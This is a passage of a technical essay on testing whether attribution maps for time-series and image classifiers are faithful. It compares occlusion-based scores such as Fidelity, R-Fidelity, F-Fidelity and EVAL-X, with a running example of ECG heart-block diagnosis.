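| Convolutional | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.936 |
| Transformer | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.854 |

The ECG figures look less impressive given that 73% of the recordings show no block, so a classifier that always answered "no block" would score 0.73. The figures for the three networks are still clearly higher than that, and they are close to one another.

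On FordA, the Bi-LSTM reached only 0.808 even on its training data, so it had not learned the task well. The Transformer classified every training series correctly but only 85.4% of the test series, so it had largely memorized the training data despite the random gaps. The convolutional network achieved good accuracy on FordA when trained with gaps, but the gaps may still have made the task harder for the other two.

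Turbé and colleagues don't report a comparison with networks trained without gaps, although nine more training runs would have been enough to measure how much the gaps lower accuracy. They also don't state whether they measured these accuracies on intact or occluded series. Anyone who uses the procedure should also train at least one network without gaps and measure the accuracy of both on intact series.

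Turbé and colleagues trained for at most 200 passes through the data with the RAdam optimizer, stopping early based on the loss on a validation set. They began with one configuration per architecture, and if it scored below 90% on the test set, they ran 64 trials to find a better one, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of layers and similar settings. Using the test set to decide when to search can make the reported accuracies slightly too high, and a validation set would have worked just as well. The description of the data split is inconsistent. According to the supplement, every dataset was divided into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, but according to the article, FordA kept its original division into 3,601 training and 1,320 test series, which makes the test set about 27% of the data.

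### The same idea for images

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, trained networks on randomly occluded photographs and compared them with ordinary networks. They altered each batch with a probability of one half, so training also included many intact images. In each altered batch, they set single pixels to zero with a probability drawn between 0 and an upper limit, and occasionally also zeroed a square of random size. The upper limit was 0.3 for ImageNet and Food101, with squares up to 10 pixels wide, and 0.25 for the small images of CIFAR-10, with squares up to 3 pixels wide.

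This last choice seems worth copying because every occlusion test starts from the network's output for an intact series, and users mostly want to classify intact series. Turbé and colleagues, however, hide less than 8% of each series in only a tenth of the training batches.

Brocki and Chung also trained networks with random erasing, an older augmentation technique that covers one rectangle per image. The accuracies on intact images were:

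| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Random pixels and squares | 92.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Random erasing | 93.1% | 75.9% | 83.5% |

Occluding random pixels and squares during training lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 2 percentage points. Brocki and Chung suggest that this may be because some altered images no longer show the class they are labelled with. They chose the settings as a compromise between accuracy and robustness, but their search varied only some of them, so other settings might lower accuracy less.

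They then hid pixels in top-first order and in the reverse order, and recorded the network's raw output for the class before softmax. Their reverse order starts with the most negative relevance, unlike the bottom-first occlusion of Turbé and colleagues, which starts with the lowest positive relevance. A good attribution method should produce a fast fall in top-first order and a slow fall, or even a rise, in the reverse order, so Brocki and Chung score each method by the area between the two curves. For Food101, averaged over 5,000 images, they obtained:

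| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Random pixels and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Gradient × input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| SmoothGrad × input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Random ranking | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SmoothGrad is the same as SmoothGrad-Squared, except that it doesn't square the gradients. On the ordinary network, Integrated Gradients did better unsigned than signed, as if the signs were meaningless. On the network trained with gaps, the signed version did more than twice as well as the unsigned one.

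The shape of the curves makes it plausible that the signs of the relevance scores are meaningful. If negative relevance marks evidence against the class, hiding the most negative pixels should raise the output. The output rose before it fell on the networks trained with random pixels and squares hidden, but fell immediately on the ordinary networks. Hiding pixels in random order produced no rise on any network. Brocki and Chung's explanation is that on the ordinary networks, the damage from unfamiliar gaps outweighed the benefit of removing evidence against the class.

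The larger areas alone would be weaker evidence. Brocki and Chung computed new maps for each network, so larger areas could also mean that the attribution methods work better on networks trained with gaps, or that these networks use their input in a simpler way. The rise is more convincing because it is a specific effect predicted from the relevances.

The output of a network trained with random erasing fell as soon as the test began hiding pixels, just as the ordinary network's did. Random erasing had hidden a single rectangle in each training image, while the test hid pixels one by one. The gaps used in training therefore have to look like the gaps in the test.

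Brocki and Chung's ranking of the methods also differs from the results of remove-and-retrain, in which gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking. They suggest this is because retraining tests a different network. The table partly supports this explanation, since both methods beat the random ranking even on the ordinary network, so training with gaps can't be the whole reason for the difference.

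### Adapting the procedure to other data

In some data, the informative patterns are much longer than seven steps. The synthetic series of Turbé and colleagues contain waves whose frequency determines the class, and each cycle lasts 10 to 50 steps. A block of seven steps never hides a full cycle, and the network can usually detect the frequency from the rest of the wave.

Longer gaps arise when chosen blocks happen to lie side by side, but mostly when a large part of the series is hidden. Suppose a compact map leads us to hide about 50 neighbouring steps in a channel of 500, or 10% of it. With β = 7, the channel has 71 blocks, and γ = 0.1 selects seven of them. The seven form one continuous gap in only about one draw in 20 million, so training almost never includes a single long gap in an otherwise intact series. With γ = 0.8, the average gap is about five blocks, or 35 steps.

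The remedy is to raise the upper limit for β to the longest gap the test is likely to make. Drawing β on a logarithmic scale keeps short gaps in the training as well, because lengths from 1 to 7 are then about as common as lengths from 7 to 49. Filter length is also a useful guide to setting the limit. The convolutional network for the heart recordings has filters that cover 11 steps, so a single block of up to seven steps cannot fill one, while a long gap in the test would fill many.

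If two channels carry nearly the same signal, hiding a value in one removes little information, because the other still provides it. We may therefore want the test to hide the same time steps in all channels at once. Such gaps are rare if training places the gaps separately in each channel. With 12 channels and γ at 0.4, the chance that a given time step is hidden in all of them is 0.4¹², or about one in 60,000. Training for such a test should use common gaps in some batches and separate gaps in others. Similarly, if the test will hide entire channels, some training batches should hide them too.

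Noise from N(0, 1) only makes sense for normalized data. If a blood pressure channel has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 15, a value near 0 is eight standard deviations below the mean, which no real patient would have. If the data can't be normalized, the noise should have the same mean and standard deviation as the channel it goes into. Even after normalization, normal noise doesn't resemble the values in a channel that is mostly zeros or takes only a few different values. Drawing replacement values at random from that channel's training data would be better. The test must use the same replacement method as training.

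Random-occlusion training makes the training data more like the test inputs, but not necessarily like the inputs that attribution methods use to compute relevance. For the heart recordings, Shapley Value Sampling and KernelShap ran the network on mixtures of the real sample and the reference input (the average series), which the training data did not contain. If one method does badly, this mismatch may be part of the reason. Using the reference values instead of noise in some training batches would reduce the problem but complicate training.

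### Which network the results apply to

The procedure avoids training a new network for each attribution method, but it requires a network trained on randomly occluded series. The test results apply to this network and do not show that explanations of a normally trained network are accurate.

An attribution map shows which time steps a network relies on, and the two networks may differ in this. An ordinary network can rely on one sharp feature of the heartbeat if that feature is always there. With random gaps, noise covers any given value 40% of the time on average, so the network trained with them benefits from learning other signs of the block as well. It may then rely on more time steps than an ordinary network would.

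It is unclear how far training with random gaps makes a network use more of its input. The Transformer that seemed to rely almost entirely on a single lead had been trained this way. Its gaps were blocks of up to seven steps, which rarely cover a whole lead, so the network could often use information from elsewhere in the same lead. Gaps that cover whole leads would probably do more to make it use several.

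For a hospital not yet using a network, the simplest solution is to train one on series with random gaps and use it for patients. The explanations, the test and the diagnoses then all concern the same network, so the hospital only has to decide whether any loss of accuracy is acceptable. Brocki and Chung think giving up some accuracy for better explanations can be worthwhile, but a loss of two percentage points may be too much in medicine.

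A hospital that already uses a network trained without occlusion could train a second network on occluded series and find that, say, Shapley Value Sampling does best on it. This would be a reason to try the method on the first network, but it would not show that the resulting maps are faithful to that network. A copy of the first network, fine-tuned on occluded series, would probably be closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but its explanations could still differ from the original's.

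## Preparing a network that is already trained

A hospital that already uses a network can first check whether the network needs preparation for an occlusion test. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) suggest hiding a random 5% or 10% of the input values and measuring how far accuracy falls. Among the networks they tested, hiding 10% lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network that detects mechanical faults from sensor data (the Boiler dataset) from 82.2% to 57.9%. The accuracy of a recurrent network that sorts sentences into positive and negative fell only from 82.5% to 79.8%. Some language models need no preparation because their original training already hid random words.

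If the accuracy hardly falls, ordinary occlusion of similar amounts is probably safe. In a smooth series, a large fall is more likely to come from the network's unfamiliarity with gaps than from the loss of information found nowhere else in the series, because the neighbours of a missing value usually show roughly what it was. For networks unfamiliar with gaps, Zheng and colleagues developed F-Fidelity, which builds on two earlier scores, Fidelity and R-Fidelity. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on randomly occluded inputs and runs the test on the copy. It also hides fewer values than an ordinary test would.

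### Fidelity

Let a sample x have t time steps and d channels, so td values in all. An attribution map selects the s values with the highest relevance. The mask m is 1 at the selected values and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying value by value. Then x ⊙ m keeps the selected values and sets the rest to zero, while x − x ⊙ m does the opposite. For n test samples with true classes y_i, the two Fidelity scores are

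Fid⁺ = (1/n) Σ_i [ 1(f(x_i) = y_i) − 1(f(x_i − x_i ⊙ m_i) = y_i) ]

Fid⁻ = (1/n) Σ_i [ 1(f(x_i) = y_i) − 1(f(x_i ⊙ m_i) = y_i) ]

Here f(x) is the class the network predicts, and 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fid⁺ is the accuracy lost by hiding the selected values, so it is a top-first score. Fid⁻ is the accuracy lost by hiding everything else, so it is a bottom-first score, although it hides all unselected values, not only those with positive relevance. A good map should have a high Fid⁺ and a low Fid⁻.

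*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) interprets a high Fid⁺ as a sign that the selected values are necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid⁻ as a sign that they are sufficient. Values can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a network can detect a heart block from either of two leads, and a map selects only one of them. Hiding that lead changes nothing, so Fid⁺ is 0, and the map would look worthless if Fid⁺ were the only measure. Keeping only that lead is enough for the diagnosis, so Fid⁻ is also 0.

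The survey also defines the scores with the predicted probability of the class instead of the accuracy. This version is more sensitive. For example, with two classes, a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it does not change the accuracy.

Both scores favour large selections. A map that selects the whole series gets a perfect Fid⁻ of 0 without identifying anything, so comparing methods only makes sense at the same s. Small selections make Fid⁻ especially vulnerable to distribution shift. If a map selects 10% of the series, the network has to classify a sample that is 90% zeros.

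### R-Fidelity: hide only a random share

In *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem with networks that classify graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. One of their datasets contains molecules, and the explanation for why a molecule causes mutations is a chemical group with only two edges. Computing Fid⁻ would mean giving the network only those two edges, although it was trained on whole molecules. They ruled out retraining because users often cannot retrain the network they want to explain.

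Each score hides only a random share of the values that Fidelity would hide, and is averaged over many random draws. The share is α⁺ of the s selected values for the top-first score, and α⁻ of the td − s others for the bottom-first score. If both shares are 1, the scores are ordinary Fidelity. If both are 0, there is no distribution shift, but every map scores zero, so a useful setting lies somewhere between.

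Hiding only a random share of the values a map selects can still separate good maps from bad ones. Suppose two maps each select 100 values, and the network depends on 80 of the first map's values but only 40 of the second's. Hiding a random half of each selection removes about 40 important values for the first map and 20 for the second, so the first map should still score higher.

The drawback is a weaker test. A smooth bump may be as clear from half its time steps as from all of them, so occluding the other half may hardly change the output, even if the network depends entirely on the bump. Averaging over more draws doesn't help.

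To validate the score, Zheng and colleagues used four datasets in which a known part of the graph determines the class. They damaged this correct explanation by leaving out some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones, and checked whether the scores got worse as the damage increased. They hid 10% of the relevant edges at a time. The rank correlation between the top-first score and the damage should be −1, and it was −0.99 or −1.00 in seven of eight combinations of network and dataset. The correlation for ordinary Fid⁺ was below −0.8 in only three. In the eighth combination both scores had a correlation of +1.00, so the most damaged explanations scored highest. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this network, which was designed to classify whole graphs, performed poorly on a task about single nodes.

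### F-Fidelity: fine-tune a copy and cap the removal

R-Fidelity has two weaknesses, according to the later paper by largely the same group. First, some networks lose accuracy even when little of the input is removed. Setting 5% of the pixels in small photographs to zero lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 73.2% to 56.7%. Second, if a map selects much of the input, removing only a share of the selection still removes a lot. F-Fidelity addresses the first weakness by fine-tuning the network and the second by capping how much is removed.

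The fine-tuning starts from a copy f_r of the trained network f, with the same weights, and minimizes

L = E[ ℓ( f_r(x − P_β ⊙ x), y ) ]

ℓ is the usual training loss, E is the average over the training data, and P_β is a random mask that covers up to a share β of the values. As in the procedure of Turbé and colleagues, one network serves for every attribution method. By default β is 0.1, far below the 80% that they allowed. The masks also hide single values and not blocks, and the replacement value is zero instead of noise.

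The cap ensures that the test never hides more than the fine-tuning did. Starting from chosen shares α⁺_orig and α⁻_orig, usually 0.5, the test uses

α⁺ = min(α⁺_orig, βtd/s)

α⁻ = min(α⁻_orig, βtd/(td − s))

The whole procedure is:

1. Copy the trained network and fine-tune the copy on randomly masked training series with their true labels.
2. For each test sample, compute the attribution map for the original network and select the s values with the highest relevance.
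3. Set a random share α⁺ of the selected values to zero and record whether the copy still predicts the true class. Do the same, separately, with a share α⁻ of the unselected values.
4. Repeat step 3 with new random draws, 50 by default, and average.
5. Subtract this average from the copy's result on the intact sample (1 if correct, 0 if not), then average over the samples.

PAM, a dataset of human activities recorded by wearable sensors, has 600 time steps and 17 sensors, so each sample has 10,200 values. With β = 0.1, the test can hide at most 1,020 of them:

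| Selected values s | Score | Hidden without the cap | Share after the cap | Hidden with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510 | Top-first | 255 | 0.5 | 255 |
| 510 | Bottom-first | 4,845 | 0.105 | 1,020 |
| 5,100 | Top-first | 2,550 | 0.2 | 1,020 |
| 5,100 | Bottom-first | 2,550 | 0.2 | 1,020 |

The cap applies to the top-first score when the map selects more than 2,040 values, a fifth of the series, and to the bottom-first score when the map selects fewer than 8,160. So the bottom-first score nearly always measures the loss from hiding a tenth of the series somewhere outside the selection.

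The cap limits how many values the test hides, but not how close together they are. Suppose the 510 selected values are 30 consecutive steps on all 17 sensors. The test hides half of them, or 255. A random mask over a tenth of the whole series hides about 51 values in that stretch, with a standard deviation of about 7, so fine-tuning will practically never include a stretch with 255 hidden. The sample as a whole has fewer hidden values than the fine-tuning samples, but the filters of a convolutional network that cover this stretch still get unfamiliar input. A simple remedy would be to hide half the values in a random stretch in some of the fine-tuning batches.

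F-Fidelity is faster than remove-and-retrain for comparing several methods. On 64 × 64 pixel photographs, Zheng and colleagues needed 2,925 seconds to fine-tune the copy and about 550 seconds to test each method. Remove-and-retrain took about 3,700 seconds per method, even with only one new network for each. Reducing the draws from 50 to 10 cut F-Fidelity's testing time per method to about 180 seconds.

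### The experiment on sensor data

Testing whether a score ranks maps correctly requires maps whose correct order is known. Zheng and colleagues made such maps by taking one Integrated Gradients map per sample and adding increasing amounts of random noise to its relevances. This gave six versions of each map, and they assumed that versions with less noise were better. They used 534 samples from PAM and 400 from Boiler, where each sample has 36 time steps and 20 channels. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, on each dataset.

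They computed each score for selections from 5% to 95% of the input in steps of 5%. They then correlated the area under each version's curve with the true ranking. They also computed the correlation separately at each selection size and averaged the results. A perfect score has a correlation of −1 for top-first occlusion, because more noise should mean a smaller fall, and 1 for bottom-first occlusion.

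| LSTM | Fidelity | Remove-and-retrain | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAM, aggregate, top-first | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| PAM, aggregate, bottom-first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PAM, single sizes, top-first | −0.88 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| PAM, single sizes, bottom-first | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boiler, aggregate, top-first | −0.98 | −0.99 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
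| Boiler, aggregate, bottom-first | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Boiler, single sizes, top-first | – | – | −0.79 | −0.78 |
| Boiler, single sizes, bottom-first | – | – | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The dashes mean that at some sizes all the versions got the same score, so there was no ranking to correlate.

On PAM, even ordinary Fidelity gives the correct aggregate ranking, and differences appear only at individual sizes. The clearest difference is in the bottom-first score on Boiler. With six versions, swapping two adjacent versions in an otherwise correct ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94, so 0.86 corresponds to two or three such swaps, while 0.22 is not much better than a random order.

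For convolutional networks on PAM, the aggregate top-first correlation for ordinary Fidelity was 0.78 instead of −1, so it mostly ranked the noisier maps higher. Jumps at the edges of scattered gaps would produce this ranking, because noise spreads the top-ranked values over the series. R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity both reached −1.00.

But this also means that fine-tuning made no difference in that case. R-Fidelity already had perfect aggregate correlations without fine-tuning in three of the four combinations of network and dataset. The fine-tuned copy improved the correlations only for the LSTM on Boiler. That copy had clearly learned to handle gaps. With 10% of the values hidden, it lost only 4.0 percentage points of accuracy, while the original lost 18.6. The convolutional network on Boiler learned much less from fine-tuning. Its copy still lost 22.5 points, compared with 24.3 for the original.

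The case for fine-tuning is stronger for images. With GradCAM, which computes a coarse attribution map from one of a network's later layers, the aggregate top-first correlation on CIFAR-100 was 0.81 for Fidelity, 0.20 for R-Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. Only F-Fidelity had the correct sign, and it was still far from −1.

### What a ranking by added noise can show

The six versions of a map differ only in the amount of noise, while real attribution methods differ in how smooth their maps are, how they treat negative evidence, and which reference input they use. A score can therefore be good at detecting noise and still be unfair to one of the methods. Even a score that only measured the smoothness of a map, without running the network, would probably put the six versions in the right order.

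The true ranking also depends on the starting map being good. If a map is worse than chance, as Hooker and colleagues found for Integrated Gradients on photographs, adding noise improves it, and the supposedly true ranking is reversed. This is unlikely on PAM and Boiler, where several different scores correlated highly with the assumed order, but the scores could share an error.

Failing this validation is therefore more informative than passing it, since passing is only a minimum requirement. A score that rates noisier versions of a reasonable map as better, as ordinary Fidelity did on PAM, is not safe to use with that network.

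Zheng and colleagues compared GradCAM and saliency maps on photographs. GradCAM scored better both top-first (0.229 against 0.202) and bottom-first (0.055 against 0.105). They expected this because GradCAM's maps are more focused, but that only makes the result plausible, and nobody knows which method was more faithful to this network. With synthetic data, methods can be compared against a known answer. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026), for example, scores several methods against informative patterns planted in the series, without hiding any part of the series.

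### Recovering the size of the important part

All these scores depend on s, and usually nobody knows how many values the network really relies on. Zheng and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions, F-Fidelity can reveal this number. The assumptions are:

- The values of each sample fall into tiers of importance, with sizes c₁, c₂, …, c_r that are the same for every sample.
- The probability of the correct class depends only on how many values in each tier remain visible, and one more visible value in a higher tier outweighs any number in the tiers below.
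- The attribution method computes exact Shapley values, so it ranks the tiers correctly.
- As long as the test hides at most βtd values, the copy is right exactly as often as the visible values allow.

Let e(s) be the expected top-first F-Fidelity score for a selection of s values. Then e(s) does not fall as s grows from 0 to c₁, and does not rise once s exceeds the larger of c₁ and βtd/α⁺_orig.

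With the PAM settings, βtd/α⁺_orig is 2,040. If the top tier has 3,000 values, the score rises up to s = 2,040, because the test hides half of the selection, all of it from the top tier. From 2,040 to 3,000, the test always hides 1,020 top-tier values, so the score stays level. Beyond 3,000, the selection also includes less important values, so fewer of the 1,020 hidden values are from the top tier and the score falls, which shows the size of the tier by where the fall starts.

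Suppose the top tier has only 500 values. The score rises until s = 500, then stays roughly level until s = 2,040, because hiding half of the selection still removes about 250 top-tier values on average. After that it falls. Here the start of the fall depends only on the test's settings, and the size of the tier is the point where the rise ends. To make the fall start at the right place, one would have to lower β or raise α⁺_orig.

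Zheng and colleagues checked this on images of coloured digits, where the digit filled 10% to 25% of the picture. The curves had the plateau predicted by the theorem, but their bends were gradual instead of sharp.

Time series fit the theorem's assumptions less well. Hiding ten neighbouring steps of a heartbeat can erase a feature that would survive the loss of ten scattered steps, so the effect depends on which steps are hidden as well as how many. The theorem also assumes that the ranking is correct, which is what the occlusion test is meant to check. The theorem can help in choosing how much of a map to display once there is other evidence that the map is faithful.

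### The copy is not the original network

F-Fidelity computes the attribution map for the original network but tests it on the outputs of the fine-tuned copy. The objection that remove-and-retrain tests the wrong network therefore also applies to F-Fidelity, but less strongly, because the copy starts from the original's weights and every attribution method is tested on the same copy.

The more fine-tuning changes the copy, the less a test of the copy tells us about the original network. The project's web page, *Finetune Fidelity (F-Fidelity)*, accurately describes the copy as a proxy model. In the photograph experiment, fine-tuning ran for 100 passes through the data and took as long as training a new network. On Boiler, it raised the convolutional network's accuracy on intact series from 82.2% to 86.4%, so the copy gives a different answer from the original on at least 4.2% of the samples.

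The loss function compares the copy's output with the true label, not with the original's output, so nothing in it keeps the copy close to the original. The theorem's fourth assumption is that the copy is right exactly as often as the visible values allow. If this holds, the copy's scores depend only on the data, and any other starting network would have led to the same scores. The closer fine-tuning comes to meeting this assumption, the less the scores reflect the hospital's own network.

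*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes an earlier evaluator, EVAL-X, which was a separate model from the start, trained to predict the label from random subsets of the input. The researchers checked it on synthetic data with 11 input features by training 2,048 more models, one for each possible subset. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these models but ranked the explanation methods in much the same order. So one model trained on random gaps can replace thousands of specially trained ones for measuring the information in the data. The check did not test whether such a model uses its input in the same way as another network.

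A separate evaluator can also be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of film reviews that only encoded the predicted label, for instance by selecting a single word that made the evaluator predict that label. The EVAL-X scores did not reveal the problem. This matters little for methods such as Integrated Gradients, which were not designed with the test in mind, but it would matter if someone tuned a new method to do well on the test.

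A small β keeps the copy closer to the original. In the earlier example of a series with 200 steps, the original network uses segment A and ignores the equally informative segment B. With β = 0.1, a mask hides at most 20 steps, only about two of them in A. The copy can still classify the series using A, so training does little to make it use B. If masks hid 80% of the series, about 16 of A's 20 steps would be missing, and using B would help the copy classify. Zheng and colleagues found that, for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a larger β made the copy more accurate on masked images but made its predictions agree less with the original's.

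GradCAM maps for the original network and the copy also highlighted the same regions in some photographs, with slightly different intensity. This is encouraging, but the maps were compared by eye on a few images, and coarse maps can look alike even if the networks differ in detail.

### Measuring agreement between copy and original

A copy can be as accurate as the original and still classify many samples differently, since two networks that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on up to 40% of the samples. The hospital should compare the two networks' outputs on each intact series, measuring how often the predicted classes match and how much the probability of the explained class differs. As a baseline, it can train a new network from random starting weights and compare it with the original in the same way. If the copy is no closer to the original than this new network is, there is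 little reason to treat it as a stand-in.

A second check should compare which time steps the two networks use. One way is to change the amplitude of the series by a few percent, one short segment at a time, and record how much each network's output changes. Changes this small keep the series within the range of the training data. A high correlation between the two networks' output changes across segments suggests that they respond to the same parts of the series. The hospital can also apply the same attribution method to both networks and correlate the relevances. That result is harder to interpret because the method's faithfulness is still in question, but low agreement would be a warning.

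If the copy has drifted too far, the fine-tuning can include a penalty for it:

L′ = E[ ℓ( f_r(x − P_β ⊙ x), y ) + λ Σ_c p_c(x) log( p_c(x) / q_c(x) ) ]

p_c(x) and q_c(x) are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to class c for the intact series. The sum is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge, and λ sets how much this counts. Using the original's predicted classes in place of the labels y would help too, because the copy would then keep the original's mistakes, and a doctor may want explanations for those above all. Zheng and colleagues did not try either change. A lower learning rate, or stopping as soon as the accuracy on masked series levels off, would be simpler first steps.

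The hospital can also leave the network unchanged and correct the test. *ICE* (2026) does this for language models by comparing the words an explanation selects with randomly selected words under the same kind of removal. The reasoning is that the effects of unfamiliar input then cancel out. In a time series, these effects cancel only if the random selection leaves gaps of the same shape. Shifting the map's pattern of hidden values along the time axis by a random number of steps would preserve the shape, except where the pattern wraps around the end of the series. The jumps at the edges of the gaps would still vary in size with the gaps' position, so the correction is only approximate, but every output in the test would come from the network the hospital uses.

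## Checking that the occluded inputs are familiar to the network

Training on random gaps should make the occluded test inputs familiar to the network. Turbé and colleagues claim that their procedure maintains "an identical distribution" between training and test, so a fall in the output "cannot be attributed to a distribution shift". *From Pixels to Perception* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, makes a similar assumption. It calls retraining unnecessary because the classifiers it compares had already learned from masked pixels.

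The replacement values have the same distribution in training and in the test, but their positions don't, because the positions are random in training and come from an attribution map in the test.

### Possible masks and common masks

Call the pattern of hidden positions a mask, m. Training draws the mask from a distribution p(m) that ignores the series x. In the test, an attribution method derives the mask from the series, so the mask follows a different distribution, q(m | x). "Familiar" can then mean two things:

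- Every mask in the test is possible in training: p(m) > 0 wherever q(m | x) > 0.
- Every mask is about as common in training as in the test: p(m) ≈ q(m | x) for each series.

Training masks can form any pattern within a channel, because blocks can be a single step long, and the limit of 80% covers most of the amounts that the test hides. But the pseudocode given earlier hides the same fraction γ of every channel. If a map concentrates on one ECG lead, the test may hide 60% of that lead and nothing in the other eleven. The pseudocode can produce such a mask only if γ is drawn separately for each channel. With 12 channels, however, separate draws would almost always hide between 20% and 60% of the whole recording, so it is better to use a common γ in some batches and separate ones in others.

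Test masks are not as common in training as they are in the test, and the synthetic data of Turbé and colleagues show how large the gap is. Each sample has six channels of 500 steps. Two of the channels contain an added wave 100 steps long, and the class depends on whether the two waves' frequencies add up to more than 60. With a perfect attribution map, the test would therefore hide only the two waves.

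How often does random occlusion cover one whole wave? Blocks have 1 to 7 steps, or 4 on average, so treat the wave as 25 blocks of four. If training hides each block independently with probability γ, the chance of hiding all 25 is γ²⁵. With blocks of seven, the wave is about 14.3 blocks long and the chance is higher:

| Share hidden (γ) | Blocks of 4 steps | Blocks of 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
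| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

Only the orders of magnitude of these figures mean much, because the calculation assumes that the blocks line up with the wave and that training hides each block independently. The pseudocode instead hides a fixed number of blocks per channel, which lowers the figures for blocks of four to about 10⁻⁹ at 0.5 occlusion and 0.002 at 0.8 occlusion.

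Averaged over all values of γ from 0 to 0.8, the chance that blocks of four completely hide one wave is 0.8²⁵/26, or about one in 7,000. A network that trains on 5,000 series for 200 passes processes a million occluded series, so about 145 of them would have one wave completely hidden. But almost all of these are heavily occluded, with 77% of their values hidden on average, whereas the network must handle a series with the wave hidden and most of the rest visible for the test. With blocks of four, fewer than one training series in a billion has a whole wave hidden and less than half of the series hidden overall. With blocks of seven, the proportion is still only about two in a million.

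The longer training gaps suggested earlier would help a lot. A single gap of 120 steps at a random position in the channel covers the whole wave about 5% of the time, unless the wave lies near one end. The training and test distributions would still differ, because occlusion based on a good map would hide the wave every time. To match the test exactly, we would have to train on masks taken from attribution maps, which would bring back the problems of remove-and-retrain.

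### Why the network may cope anyway

A rare mask need not cause trouble if its parts are familiar to the network. In the convolutional network for the heart recordings, each 11-step filter overlaps three or four of the four-step blocks, so when half the blocks are occluded, it receives only noise 6% to 13% of the time. A first-layer filter in the middle of a 100-step gap also receives only noise, as it did many times in training. If the later layers have learned to ignore the filter's outputs in short gaps, they may ignore them in long gaps too.

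It is less clear that the later layers can handle the occluded inputs, because they combine outputs from longer stretches of the series. A recurrent network must also carry information across the gap, and its training includes few gaps of 100 steps.

We can't assume from the training procedure alone that a network copes with occluded inputs, because random erasing failed in Brocki and Chung's experiments.

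### What an ideal network would compute

*Have We Learned to Explain?* has a proof of what a network learns from random masks if training succeeds perfectly. The evaluator EVAL-X hides each input value with probability one half. Its training maximizes the average log probability of the true class y. Because the masks are independent of both the input and the class, this average splits into one term per mask:

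Σ_m p(m) E_{x,y}[ log q(y | x_m) ]

Here x_m is the input after masking and q is the evaluator's output. As with the earlier cross-entropy loss, the best q is the true probability of the class given the visible values. If the evaluator can detect which values are hidden, it can fit each mask separately and maximize all the terms at once.

The weights p(m) don't affect this solution as long as they are all nonzero. With unlimited capacity and data, it would therefore be enough for the test masks to be possible in training. In practice, they must also be reasonably common, because an error on a mask with a weight of 10⁻⁸ adds almost nothing to the training loss.

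The earlier check of EVAL-X against 2,048 separately trained models doesn't show how well a real network handles rare masks, because none of the masks in that check were rare. With 11 input features and 10,000 training samples, each mask comes up about five times in every pass through the data. By contrast, one sample of the synthetic time series has 3,000 values and about 10⁹⁰³ possible masks.

Because random masks are independent of the class, they also avoid the leak that affects remove-and-retrain. The paper's example is L2X, which trains two models together, one to select input values and one to predict the class from them. On images of handwritten digits, L2X selected a single pixel per image and still classified 96.0% of the images correctly. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, so the selecting model must have chosen a different position for each digit, and the predicting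 model must have learned which position meant which digit. A network retrained on these selections could learn this too, but EVAL-X, which was trained only on random masks, classified 11.4% of the images correctly from the same selections, about the same as guessing.

The low figure doesn't by itself prove that the pixel was uninformative. The images have 784 pixels, and hiding each with probability one half leaves 392 visible on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X almost never trained on an image with one visible pixel. The conclusion is safe here, since no model should recognize a digit from one pixel, but the same lack of training could make a network fail on a rare mask that leaves plenty of evidence visible. Drawing a new hidden share for each batch, as Turbé and colleagues do, at least trains the network on both light and heavy occlusion.

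### When noise looks like data

The proof requires that a hidden value be recognizable, so EVAL-X marks it with a symbol outside the range of real values. Normal noise in normalized data lies inside that range. The best a network can then do is average over the masks that might have produced the occluded series x̄:

P(y | x̄) = Σ_m P(m | x̄) P(y | x̄, m)

Suppose all values in a series are independent draws from N(0, 1), and the class is 1 if the fifth value is positive. Training hides the fifth value half the time. If a special symbol marks hidden values, an ideal network gives class 1 a probability of 1 when the fifth value is 1.2 and 0.5 when it is hidden, so the test measures a fall of 0.5.

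If noise from N(0, 1) replaces the fifth value instead, the network can't distinguish a real 1.2 from noise, and its best output is 0.75. When the test hides the value, the new noise is positive half the time, so the output is 0.75 or 0.25 and averages 0.5. The average fall is now 0.25, so the measured effect has halved even though the network has made no mistake and the value matters as much as before.

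This ambiguity should matter less for heartbeats, because noise stands out in a smooth signal. If the signal is near 0.5, a single noise value falls within 0.05 of it only about 3.5% of the time, and such a replacement hardly changes the series. The ambiguity could be serious in data that fluctuate strongly from step to step.

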